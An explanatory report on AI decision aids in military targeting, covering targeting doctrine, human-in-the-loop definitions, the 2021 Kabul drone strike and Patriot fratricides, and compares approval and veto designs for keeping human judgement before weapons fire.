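# AI Decision Aids in the Firing Sequence of Weapons and the Place of Human Judgement

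## Decision aids, weapons and the people who decide to fire

Armed forces increasingly rely on computer systems that search drone video, satellite images and intercepted messages for targets, then suggest them to a soldier or an officer. These systems are decision aids, though official papers mostly call them "decision support systems", or AI-DSS when they run on AI. The forces that use them generally say that a person still decides whether to fire. How much that decision matters depends on what the person does between the suggestion and the shot.

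The US Army's Project Shrike, built by Army Futures Command, identifies a target in a drone's video feed and drafts the "call for fire", the formal request for artillery to hit that target. A soldier then accepts or rejects the request on a screen. Alexei Hoffman, a former artillery observer, reported in 2026 for the Modern War Institute at West Point that soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had already run the system at a training centre. The sequence is shorter still when an armed drone replaces the artillery. Software recommends a target, an officer approves it and the drone fires.

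Several people shape the decision to fire. The officer who presses the button can refuse, but did not find the target, may have seen no alternatives to it, and perhaps had only a few seconds to look. Others include the commander who allowed that officer to approve strikes and the engineers who set the confidence threshold at which the software flags a target.

### What a decision aid does

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) sort the work of these aids into describing, predicting and recommending. One aid may do any or all of these. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives an example of all three. An aid describes when it labels a vehicle in an image as an armoured fighting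 vehicle, predicts when it gives 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy tank and a threat, and recommends when it proposes long-range artillery as the best response.

Each step leaves the user less to work out. A user who sees only the label must still determine whose vehicle it is, whether it matters and what to do about it, while one who sees the recommendation can simply agree. If the 85% figure is accurate, about fifteen in every hundred vehicles with that score are not threatening enemy tanks, and the user usually has no quick way to tell which ones, or whether the figure is accurate.

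*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates computerised decision aids to the 1970s, when engineers wrote the decision rules by hand. These older aids give the same output for the same input, and an expert can trace why. Most of the current interest concerns machine learning, where the system derives its own rules from examples. It identifies a missile by how closely the object resembles the things that people labelled "missile" in its training data. Such a system can handle problems that nobody knows how to write rules for, but the user often cannot inspect the reasons for its output.

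Wood and colleagues also separate aids that process intelligence from aids that nominate targets. Software that transcribes and translates intercepted radio traffic leaves the choice of target to the people who read the transcript, while software that ranks people or buildings for attack has already made much of that choice. Both may make the same mistakes, but the consequences differ.

### The targeting cycle and release authority

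Decisions to use force do not begin when somebody looks at a target on a screen. They come out of a longer process, the targeting cycle, which armed forces divide up in various ways. SIPRI's version condenses several published doctrines into four phases:

1. Commanders set the goals of the targeting effort. AI has little direct role here so far, although computer wargames may influence the goals.
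2. Staff identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack. Aids reportedly already nominate and rank targets at this stage, for instance by picking out people whose daily behaviour resembles that of existing suspects. Some commentators think they could also improve estimates of harm to civilians.
3. Forces carry out the mission: they find the particular person or object and attack. Aids can track the target's location and indicate which weapon is available and suitable.
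4. Staff assess the effect of the attack, and aids can help them estimate the damage.

In real operations these phases overlap, and staff go back to earlier ones. The firing sequence runs from identifying a particular target to releasing a weapon at it, and includes the last chance to stop. It falls mainly in phase 3, but a person or building may be attacked because of a list that somebody drew up weeks before.

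NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2021), divides targeting into six phases and also distinguishes deliberate from dynamic targeting, a difference that affects how much a person can check. In deliberate targeting, staff have validated the target and planned the attack in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up unexpectedly or were not located in time to plan for, and normally takes place within about the current 24 hours.

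In both, somebody must hold release authority, the power to permit a weapon to be fired. NATO calls this "target engagement authority" and defines it as the authority granted to a commander to approve an engagement. The commander may delegate it to subordinates if the rules of the operation allow, after weighing the type of target, the risk and the likely harm to civilians and their property. The operation plan names the holders of this authority.

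The person with the authority to approve a strike is often not the one who fires. *Cleared hot*, an undated US Air Force article by Thompson from when the MQ-1 Predator drone still flew alongside the larger MQ-9 Reaper, describes the approval process at a wing that flew both. Most of the wing's strikes were dynamic, meaning they were not planned in advance. The crew reported a target to a controller with the ground force, who took it to the ground commander. The commander consulted a targeting specialist about collateral damage and a military lawyer about the law. The first one-star general in the chain of command then had to approve the strike before the pilot was cleared to fire. The process took from a few minutes to several hours.

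Release authority can also move down the chain of command. During the campaign against the Islamic State group, the head of US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, at first had to decide what risk was acceptable in any strike that might kill civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reports that the coalition later let the task force commander or a deputy decide. A Pentagon spokesman said that the standards had not changed and that delegation made targeting faster. The person who decides can therefore be a general with a lawyer at hand or someone much closer to the screen, and an aid that speeds up the work adds to the pressure to delegate the decision.

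### Autonomous weapons and the loop

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense directive on these weapons uses nearly the same words, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The definition does not require AI. Some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons, and missiles that pick out enemy radars by themselves have existed for decades.

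Governments took much longer to agree on wording. Experts from many countries have negotiated over it in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a system that finds, chooses and attacks a target without a human operator stepping in at any of those stages. A weapon can meet this description even if an operator set the parameters of the target. For example, an operator might send a drone to attack any tank in a valley, and the drone would then select the tank.

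The group's chair told diplomats preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted a characterisation by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria welcomed the agreement but complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes to the group's text at the last minute.

People in this debate usually describe the human role by its place in a "loop", the repeated cycle of finding a target, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon needs no human input after activation. If the person does nothing, whether from distraction, doubt or a lost radio link, a weapon with a human on the loop will still fire, while one with a human in the loop will not.

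American usage differs a little. The Pentagon speaks of a human in the loop when a weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, and this includes a missile that steers itself after launch. The definition does not depend on how the operator selected the target, so it covers both an officer who accepts a decision aid's top suggestion after two seconds and one who first watches the video for an hour.

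### Where an aid becomes a weapon that decides

In theory, the line between a decision aid and an autonomous weapon is clear enough. Blanchard and Bruun base it on who makes the decision about a particular target. The user of a decision aid makes that decision at the time, for example about a specific vehicle. People who deploy an autonomous weapon decide beforehand in general terms, such as a type of vehicle, an area and a period, and the weapon applies that decision to whatever it encounters.

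Suppose image-recognition software mistakes a tractor with a long boom for a rocket launcher. If the software runs an autonomous weapon, the weapon attacks the tractor unless something stops it. If it runs a decision aid, a red box appears on a screen, and the farmer is harmed only if a person believes the identification and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun call the risk direct for the weapon and indirect for the aid. To prevent harm from the weapon, people must build in limits before launch or keep some means of shutting it down. With the aid, much depends on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore its output.

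The distinction between decision aids and autonomous weapons is less clear in the field. Blanchard and Bruun themselves give the example of the American Patriot air-defence system. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target, and the operator engages it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target without the operator. Both modes use the same radar and missiles, and the crew moves the system from one category to the other by changing a setting.

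A crew can also end up using a decision aid as an autonomous weapon without changing any setting. If a screen like Project Shrike's offers four fire missions a day, the soldier has time to compare each one with other sources, and turns some down. If it offers four a minute, and the first two hundred were all sound, the soldier may start to press "accept" as each one comes up. The guns then hit whatever the software nominates, including the tractor. A person has approved every mission, so the human is still in the loop by any of the usual definitions, but a false identification now leads to force almost as directly as it would in an autonomous weapon. Blanchard and Bruun call such aids "de facto" autonomous weapons.

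A high approval rate does not prove that soldiers have stopped checking the aid's recommendations. If every recommendation is sound, a soldier who checks each one will approve as many as a soldier who has stopped checking. The two would respond differently to a bad recommendation, but their unit may not discover this until it receives one.

It is hard to classify a system by its hardware or code alone, because a hurried crew may have almost no room to refuse a recommendation that a careful staff using the same software would be free to reject. How the aid is connected to the weapon also matters. In some experimental programmes, the aid feeds directly into fire control and cues the weapon automatically for the user, which removes steps at which somebody might have noticed a mistake.

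### Why armed forces want aids, and why critics worry

The most obvious reason to use AI decision aids is that satellites, drones and radars collect far more data than analysts can go through by hand. Wood and colleagues think some automated processing is becoming unavoidable. Capacity is also short later in the targeting process. JAPCC's *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, notes that the alliance has set up its targeting staff to handle only a small number of targets a day. NATO has since bought the Maven Smart System, a data and targeting platform.

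Decision aids could also make targeting faster. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the main report for the ICRC, cites estimates that searching for and analysing a target could take minutes instead of hours, and seconds instead of minutes. Hoffman's article for the Modern War Institute shows why soldiers care about speed. In the traditional American system, an observer sees the target, a fire support officer checks the request against the positions and plans of friendly troops, an airspace cell makes sure that no aircraft is in the way, and a commander or a delegate approves. In Ukraine, where both sides watch the ground constantly from the air, a vehicle that stops in the open may be gone or destroyed before a request passes all these checks. In the summer of 2023, Hoffman watched two Ukrainian soldiers near Zaporizhzhia complete the whole sequence in ninety seconds, with one flying the drone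 and the other doing everything else. Software such as Project Shrike brings the same reduction in staff to American units.

Supporters expect civilians to benefit too. The laws of war require attackers to take all feasible precautions, and an officer who has more information sooner should be better able to take them. This hope is reasonable, but it assumes that the officer spends the time saved on checking rather than on further strikes.

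Critics doubt that assumption. Faster work can mean more attacks before anyone learns that civilians are present, and the ICRC points out that armies have deliberately slowed down to reduce civilian deaths, a practice called "tactical patience". Compressing the staff also removes chances to object to a bad target. In the chain that Hoffman describes, different people did the checks because no one person had all the information, and each handover let somebody object, even if nobody had planned it as a safeguard. When one tool merges those steps, Holland Michel argues, the person at the end may be deciding only whether to trust the tool.

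The person using a decision aid may trust it too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. Wood and colleagues add a moral worry, that people will hand the software the burden of choosing who might live or die. An aid influences even a user who checks every suggestion carefully, because its ranking determines what the user looks at. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI warns that opponents will try to deceive these systems, including by tampering with their data. Such worries motivate the demand for "meaningful human control", which requires people to understand and influence a use of force well enough to be responsible for it.

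Hoffman wants commanders to be able to delegate more, and would create a formal qualification for the soldier who turns drone video into a strike. He writes that no Army publication currently states what the soldier at the approve button must know or be qualified to judge.

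## The firing sequence of an unmanned aircraft and where an aid can enter it

"Firing sequence" is not an official American term, and the US Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) has no entry for it among its roughly 2,500. Engineers speak of sequences in a narrow sense. A US Navy training text, *Glossary and Acronyms*, defines the intervalometer as a device that controls the release of an aircraft's weapons at a set interval or in a set order. In its wider sense, the term also covers the decisions people make before the intervalometer runs.

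The nearest official equivalent is a list of six steps for dynamic targeting: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers often call it the "kill chain". The US Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018) sets out what each step requires and should produce. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022) contains the detailed procedures that the American services share, but its distribution is restricted.

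### From detection to impact

The two-person crew of an MQ-9 Reaper sits in a ground station that may be thousands of kilometres from the aircraft. The pilot flies it and releases its weapons, while the sensor operator aims the cameras and the laser. Intelligence analysts elsewhere watch the same video. Most of the people who decide whether to strike join only later.

First the crew or the analysts find something, such as a truck parked where trucks do not usually park. They know very little about it yet. Under doctrine, they can treat the truck as a potential target, keep watching it, leave it for a planned attack, or discard it and perhaps put it on the no-strike list. If they lose interest, the sequence ends without anyone having to stop a weapon. Software that searches video or satellite images for unusual activity can enter the sequence here. What it misses also matters, because analysts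 may never look at a place it did not flag.

To fix the target, the sensor operator focuses the cameras on it and analysts compare the picture with other intelligence. This should give them an accurate location, an estimate of how long the target will remain open to attack, and "positive identification", which the US Department of Defense defines as identification derived from observing and analysing the target's characteristics, such as its appearance or its electronic signals. Software that labels objects can help at this step. However, such observation mostly establishes what an object is, such as a truck, rather than whose it is or what the driver intends. Before anyone fires, doctrine also requires "combat identification", a characterisation accurate enough to support the decision to engage.

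Tracking starts once the location is definite and continues until the attack has had its effect. The sensor operator keeps the camera on the truck, and analysts note where it stops and whom its occupants meet. If they lose the truck, they must fix its location again and may have to find it again, so a bank of cloud can end a strike. Automatic tracking makes such a loss less likely, but the tracker could switch to a similar truck at a junction without anyone noticing.

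The fourth step is confusingly named "target", and it includes most of the formal decisions. Staff check the truck against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the lists of places they may not strike. They choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and clear the airspace. Someone with release authority then decides whether to approve the attack. At the wing that Thompson described, the people consulted at this point included a military lawyer and a one-star general. Any of them could object, but none had found the truck. The lawyer and the general knew about the truck only from the video and from what the crew and the analysts told them. Aids can propose a weapon, model the blast or rank the truck against other targets.

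Because this step takes so long, doctrine lets staff start it while the earlier ones are still under way. A specialist may be working out the blast radius before the analysts have settled what the truck is. This makes the strike somewhat harder to stop, because an analyst who begins to doubt the identification has to interrupt people already preparing to act on it.

In the engage step, the crew must receive and understand the order before the pilot releases the weapon. Combat identification continues after the approval, and the crew and the controlling headquarters are supposed to watch throughout the engagement for any change that affects the decision. If a bus pulls up beside the truck, the pilot can hold fire and anyone in contact with the crew can call for an abort.

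Sometimes the crew can still prevent the harm after release. A laser-guided missile such as the Hellfire flies towards a spot of laser light that the sensor operator holds on the target. In the seconds before impact, the operator can divert the missile by moving the spot to empty ground. This works only if somebody notices the problem early enough and empty ground is within the missile's reach. The crew cannot do this with a bomb that steers to fixed satellite coordinates.

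Finally, the crew and analysts assess what the weapon did. If it clearly missed, a commander may authorise a second attack at once. An error at this stage can hide a mistake or lead to another strike, though it cannot harm the first target.

In a deliberate operation, these steps are more or less a series of gates. This is less true with an armed drone. The US Department of Defense notes that one aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons may complete every step by itself, and that the approval process may be "much abbreviated" if that aircraft finds and identifies the target. Lawyers and generals take part because the rules for a given operation include them, not because the MQ-9 requires them, and different rules can leave them out.

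### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

People made every decision in all six steps of a US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike that autumn, and CBS News reported that his review remained classified. A second review, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022), also remained classified. The public record therefore consists largely of what senior officers told reporters and 66 partly redacted pages of the military's first investigation. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* describes the release of those pages.

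*General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021), a US Central Command press briefing by the general in charge of the region, gives the most detailed timeline. Three days before the strike, ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State group, had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians at Kabul airport. In the 36 hours before the strike, commanders at the airport and the strike cell (the team running the operation) received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks. Some of the reports contradicted each other, and several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla.

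Up to six MQ-9s were watching a compound that intelligence had linked to ISIS-K when a white Corolla arrived at 8:52 a.m. Two men got out and took a bag from a third. This was the find step. It was reasonable on its own, and Said also thought the strike cell had good reason to be interested in the car.

The fix step went wrong, although the cell knew exactly where the car was and correctly identified its colour and model. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, Said concluded that the error was inferring that the intelligence referred to "that house and that car", and that the intelligence itself had probably not failed. McKenzie, however, had told reporters in September that the house was definitely associated with ISIS-K and that militants had launched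 rockets from it within a day of the strike.

The cell tracked the Corolla for about eight hours without losing it or confusing it with another one. It watched the car stop at a building that, officers later learned, housed the office of the aid organisation Nutrition and Education International. Men unloaded bags and jugs there at 11:19. At about that time, a report came in that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies in the city. In the afternoon, men loaded the boot with what the cell took to be explosives. According to Common Dreams, they were water containers. The bag from the morning also seemed significant to the cell because the airport bomber had used a computer bag.

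Said called this confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Each stop was ambiguous, and each time the cell chose the reading that fitted its existing belief. Longer observation made this worse, because it supplied more ambiguous events. McKenzie insisted that this "was not a rushed strike", but also said that his forces had lacked the time to establish a pattern of life, meaning the normal routine of the people they were watching. Both statements can be true, because even a long watch of eight hours is far too short to learn that a driver makes the same rounds every week.

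In the target step, commanders judged with "reasonable certainty" that the car was an imminent threat and used the rules of engagement for self-defence. They waited until it was stationary and chose a single Hellfire with a fuse set to detonate inside the car. These precautions would have reduced the harm to bystanders if the car had held a bomber, but they could not correct the mistaken identification.

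The car pulled into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport at 4:51 in the afternoon, and the missile hit it at 4:53. The strike cell believed that the area was clear of civilians and reported two adult men. Careful study of the video, Said later found, showed a child at the compound two minutes before launch. This was the last real chance to stop the strike, but it was hard to use. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the support teams operating the aircraft could give the cell further context only through a secure chat. Anyone who noticed a small figure had to type a message, and someone in the cell had to read it, within about two minutes.

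The assessment then seemed to support the decision, because the cell reported a second explosion, which fitted the theory that the car was full of explosives. Investigators later decided that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car. Analysts saw signs of civilian casualties within minutes. Central Command acknowledged the possibility about six hours after the strike, but three days later the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff still called the strike "righteous". McKenzie admitted the mistake on 17 September.

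The review found no violation of the law. It recommended countering confirmation bias, sharing information better and checking more carefully for civilians. The Army Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021) reports that one idea was to put a "red team" in the strike cell to point out that the activity on the screen could also be innocent. Apparently none of the many people who watched the Corolla had that job.

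Software might have helped save Ahmadi's family in the final two minutes if it had picked out the child and the warning had reached someone who could call off the strike. It would have helped much less earlier in the day, because the labels "car", "man", "bag" and "container" would all have been correct and the cell would still have had to decide what they meant. A threat score could have made matters worse. If it drew on the same reports about white Corollas, it would have repeated the original mistake while appearing to confirm it independently.

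### Three positions for an aid

How far an aid can affect a strike like this depends on how it connects to the weapon. The aid may advise a person, its output may be a condition that must be met before the weapon can fire, much as a driver must press the brake before a car will start, or its output may release the weapon. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports that American commanders tend to distinguish more simply between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. An aid whose output is a condition for firing does not clearly fit either category.

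The positions differ in what happens if the aid produces nothing and what happens if it is wrong. The second question follows from Blanchard and Bruun's distinction between direct and indirect risk.

| Position of the aid | If it produces nothing | If it wrongly identifies a target |
|---|---|---|
| It advises a person | People can still find a target and fire | Harm follows only if a person acts on the error |
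| Its output is a condition for firing | The weapon cannot fire | One barrier is gone, but a person must still decide to fire |
| It triggers the release | The weapon does not fire, unless people have another way to fire it | The weapon attacks unless someone stops it in time |

Both questions are needed to tell whether an aid advises, is a condition for firing, or triggers it. If the aid produces nothing, the weapon may go unfired whether the aid is a condition or a trigger. If the aid is wrong, a person can still intervene before the error causes harm, whether the aid advises or is a condition.

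A condition can only prevent a shot, which makes it seem the safest of the three. For example, software could keep a drone's missile locked whenever it detects a person within fifty metres of the target. Such a lock might have prevented the launch in Kabul if the software had recognised a partly hidden child. But a crew that trusts the lock may stop searching for bystanders and treat an open lock as evidence that there are none. The software can also wrongly block an attack that the crew urgently needs. Crews who have experienced this will want an override, and once they use it routinely, the lock works only as advice.

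The order of the two decisions also matters. Suppose the operator presses the fire button first and the weapon waits until the software reports a match. Although the shot requires both, after the press the software alone determines when the weapon fires, and therefore what it fires at. If a different vehicle drives into view and the software reports a match, the weapon fires. The aid is then a trigger to which a person has consented in advance. For the aid to be only a condition, the person has to decide last, with the software's result already on the screen. Engineers can build this order into a weapon in several ways.

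### Labels on an MQ-9's video

Software that draws labelled boxes on an MQ-9's video is the clearest example of an advisory aid. If it fails, the crew still have the video and can work as crews did before. A wrong label can cause harm only if a person believes it.

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, made with the AI Now Institute, illustrates how much influence such advice can have. The strike it describes is fictional, and Airwars, which campaigns on civilian harm, wrote it as a warning, so it cannot show how often this happens. In the story, software rates how likely a man is to belong to the opposing army and gives him seven out of ten. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence and skips part of it. A drone then films people loading trucks, and its software labels the cargo as large boxes or crates and the people, based on their size and gait, as military-aged males. The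 analyst concludes that the cargo is probably connected with recent attacks and urgently recommends a strike before the trucks leave.

People made a similar final inference about Ahmadi's car without any labels, but the labels do contribute to the inference here. Unlike "crate", which describes an object, "military-aged male" includes part of a judgement about whether the army may attack. An officer who reads it has less reason to wonder whether the figure is a teenager or a woman in loose clothes, even though the software bases the label only on size and gait.

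An aid that has visibly failed is fairly harmless because the crew know they must look for themselves, but a working aid that detects nothing gives no such warning. Crews used to seeing a box around every person may assume that an area without boxes is empty. The child in the Kabul courtyard was hard to see on the video, and an experienced crew could be even less likely to search for such a figure if the software had marked only two adults. The missing box would still influence the crew's judgement, and it is harder to question than a label.

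The same software can also move to a different place in the firing sequence without new code. Its "hostile" label becomes a condition for firing if a unit forbids its pilots to fire at anything without that label, and a trigger if an engineer connects it to the release mechanism.

### Small drones that home after losing their link

A small attack drone is itself the munition, so it has no separate moment of release. The operator's decisive act is to mark a target on the video and commit the drone to the attack. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link before the drone arrives, so Ukrainian firms have built homing modules for the last part of the flight. Wood and colleagues mention one from TAF Drones and a similar product from The Fourth Law. TAF Drones advertises precise targeting even when the link is lost or the target is moving.

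Until the link is lost, the operator can do almost everything an MQ-9 crew can do, usually without a lawyer or general on the call. The operator finds the vehicle, looks at it, marks it and can still steer the aircraft away. After the link is lost, software compares the camera image with the marked vehicle and steers the aircraft towards it.

If that software finds nothing, the drone may fly into the ground or continue on its last heading, depending on the maker. If the software drifts onto a neighbouring vehicle, the drone hits that vehicle and nobody can prevent it. In terms of errors, the software is therefore in the third position for the last part of the flight, even though a person chose the target. American policy would generally call such a weapon semi-autonomous, because an operator selected what it attacks.

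When the gap between marking a target and impact is short, it seems fair to say that the operator made the decision. If an operator marks a tank three seconds before impact, the homing software has no more part in the decision than the fins on an artillery shell. With a gap of two minutes, the tank's crew may have got out to surrender, or an ambulance may have stopped next to it, and the operator's decision no longer rests on the facts. The enemy also determines, by jamming, when the operator's control ends. The operator therefore cannot safely assume a chance to abort at the last moment and has to decide, when marking the target, whether the attack would still be acceptable without one.

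The change is more serious if the drone loses the marked vehicle and then looks for another that resembles it, because it then selects a target that no person has seen. Wood and colleagues put weapons that make the final selection within preset limits in one class of "last mile" autonomy, and fail-safes for lost links in another. A drone with a search function can move from the second class to the first mid-flight. Two modules that look identical in a brochure could differ in whether they have this function.

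Reliability matters more when nobody can intervene, but little information about it is public. Wood and colleagues examine the South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile, whose algorithm is advertised as having learned from more than 800,000 image frames. That many frames would make a little over nine hours of film at 24 frames a second, or less than four hours at 60. They ask whether this is enough for a weapon that will probably kill the people in the vehicles it hits. The comparison with film is somewhat unfair, as they partly concede, because developers probably chose the images with care, and an algorithm can learn more from 800,000 varied pictures than from nine hours of continuous video. Still, an operator cannot work out from the number of frames how often the algorithm picks the wrong vehicle in smoke, at dusk or among burnt-out wrecks.

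### Uncrewed aircraft that fly with a fighter

Air forces are also developing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that accompany a piloted fighter. Examples include Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, the Turkish Kizilelma and Anduril's Fury. According to the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), the designers of Fury and similar aircraft want them to draw fire, extend the range of the fighter's sensors and give the pilot extra seconds to decide when and how to strike.

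An uncrewed aircraft that only reports to the pilot is an adviser. If it sends nothing, the pilot still has the fighter's own radar and can attack or leave. If it reports an airliner as a bomber, no one is hurt unless the pilot acts on the report. But the aircraft may be far ahead because the fighter's sensors do not reach that far, so its report may be all the pilot has. A few extra seconds to check the report do not help much if there is nothing to compare it with.

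The firing sequence changes when the uncrewed aircraft carries the missile. In late 2025, the Kizilelma and the Ghost Bat each destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. In the Australian test, the Ghost Bat worked with a piloted F/A-18F fighter, which tracked the target, and the crew of an E-7A radar aircraft authorised the shot. A person therefore approved one attack on one known target, and an error in the Ghost Bat's own software could have caused a wrong attack only if that crew had missed it. The test demonstrated the equipment well but tested the human role only lightly, because the range contained a single target with nobody on board.

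Other trials have given the software more to do. Wood and colleagues describe one in which the German company Helsing installed its Centaur system in a Saab Gripen E fighter. Centaur had full control of the flight and of simulated air combat against another Gripen with a human pilot. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, and reported that it could acquire decades of virtual combat experience in 24 hours. A person on board supervised the whole test and could have flown the aircraft if Centaur had produced nothing, or taken over if it had made a bad choice. If the same software controlled an unmanned aircraft carrying a real missile, no one on board could step in after either failure, and a bad choice could lead to a real launch.

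Full mission autonomy, as Wood and colleagues call it, would delegate the most to the aircraft. A commander would set a broad goal, and the aircraft would plan and carry out its own attack. The software would trigger the weapon release without anyone having approved the particular target. A pilot in a nearby fighter could at best call off an attack after noticing that it had begun.

An uncrewed jet could occupy several of these positions on a single flight. It might report a radar site to the pilot, attack it once the pilot approves, and a minute later defend itself against a missile battery under a general permission. Wood and colleagues expect the demands on the pilot to grow with the number and sophistication of the aircraft under command, and the pace of combat to make the human look like a bottleneck. The slowest approvals would presumably disappear first, and approvals are often slow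 because the target is hard to identify.

### One approval for many targets

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate among themselves. One person may launch dozens, and guiding each one is hardly practical. The result of the test for a swarm depends on what the person approved.

If the software presents twenty vehicles, each with an image and a position, and an officer approves the list, the software's output is advice, at least on paper. At ten seconds a picture, the officer needs more than three minutes to check them all, and may well look at the first few and accept the rest. If the officer instead approves an attack on all rocket launchers within a certain area, there is no list to check. Pressing the same button then makes the software a trigger, because the swarm will attack whatever the software classifies as a launcher.

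The number of targets approved at once also changes what an error rate means. If the software is right about each target 95% of the time, an officer who approves one target has a 5% chance of hitting the wrong thing, while an officer who approves twenty should expect one wrong target on average. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. They may not be independent, since drones with the same software will tend to make the same mistakes. The average would stay the same, but the errors would cluster. Most attacks might have none, while one might have ten because the software mistook a village's tractors with long booms for targets. Several attacks without errors would therefore give a commander little reason to be confident about the next.

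If drones can redistribute targets among themselves, some targeting decisions remain after an officer approves the list. For example, if the drone assigned to the third vehicle is shot down, another may take over its task, approaching from a different side and perhaps losing contact with the group on the way. The officer approved an image taken by the first drone, so the second has to determine whether the vehicle it detects is the same one. Wood and colleagues see the behaviour of armed drones after they lose the swarm or its leader as a central concern.

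They also warn that a swarm may reach decisions in a way so foreign to people that it undermines supervision during the attack and complicates any review afterwards. After Kabul, Said could interview 29 people, 22 of them directly involved in the operation, and work out from their answers where the inference about the car had failed.

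## Designs that keep a person's approval before firing

Several designs would let software speed up targeting while a person still decides before the weapon fires. They differ most in what happens if that person does nothing, which matters because operators in combat are often slow to respond, distracted or cut off from their commanders.

### Approval and veto

A person who must approve firing is in the loop, while one who can only veto it, here within a fixed time, is on the loop. Both can see the same picture on the same screen and have the same amount of time.

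Suppose software marks a lorry as a rocket launcher and gives the operator ten seconds to respond. After four seconds a radio call comes in about something else, and the operator doesn't look back at the screen until twelve seconds have passed. If the system needs approval to fire, the request has expired and the lorry drives on, but if it fires unless the operator vetoes the shot, the same behaviour means the missile is already in the air.

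Let p be the probability that the operator fails to respond in time, and a the probability that an operator who does respond accepts a false target. The probability of attacking that false target is (1 − p)a under approval and p + (1 − p)a under a veto, so the veto adds exactly p. If operators miss 20% of the prompts and accept 30% of the false targets they respond to, approval leads to attacks on 24% of false targets and a veto to attacks on 44%. Approval also lowers the probability of attacking a real target by p compared with a veto, because the system does not fire when the operator is too late to confirm. If the operator always responds in time, the two designs give identical results, so approval does not protect against an operator who agrees too readily.

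In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018), a roboticist who chaired a group campaigning for robot arms control, rejects both designs. He argues that a veto undermines the law's presumption in favour of civilians, because the attack goes ahead unless somebody prevents it. A countdown also pushes people into fast, automatic thinking that suppresses doubt. His evidence against approval is an experiment with an interface for Tomahawk missiles, in which operators who approved a single recommendation became less accurate when it was wrong. He could accept a program that lists several targets for a person to choose from, if the person has time to deliberate, though he warns that a ranked list tempts people to take the top entry. That warning weakens his distinction, because a list with one strong candidate and four weak ones is close to a single recommendation. He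 objects to approval mostly because of haste and deference, and offering a list doesn't prevent either.

The crew of a Patriot air-defence system can switch between a mode that requires their approval before firing and an automatic mode that leaves them only a veto. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the United States fielded briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's users could tolerate a high risk of mistaken shots, but Patriot operates in much busier skies. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who has worked with air-defence systems for over 35 years, had advised against using the automatic mode on ordinary aircraft. The Army came to rely on the automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for Patriot crews to take part in every step.

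During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and then a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. This in effect added an approval step to a system that would otherwise fire unless someone stopped it. When radar interference then produced a false missile track, the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and its missile destroyed the F-18.

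An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this unfair hindsight, and it seems odd to rely on a last-second veto in a procedure meant to provide a second look. The approval step failed because the same order could mean "get ready" or "fire", depending on a setting the officer did not know about or had forgotten.

Stricter approval can also endanger the people a weapon is meant to protect. Bode and Watts (2021) report in *Meaning-less Human Control* that after the two incidents, Patriot crews needed specific authorisation from the Air Force for each engagement. In Hawley's view this "took Patriot out of the fight", since a ballistic missile may hit a barracks before the crew defending it gets an answer.

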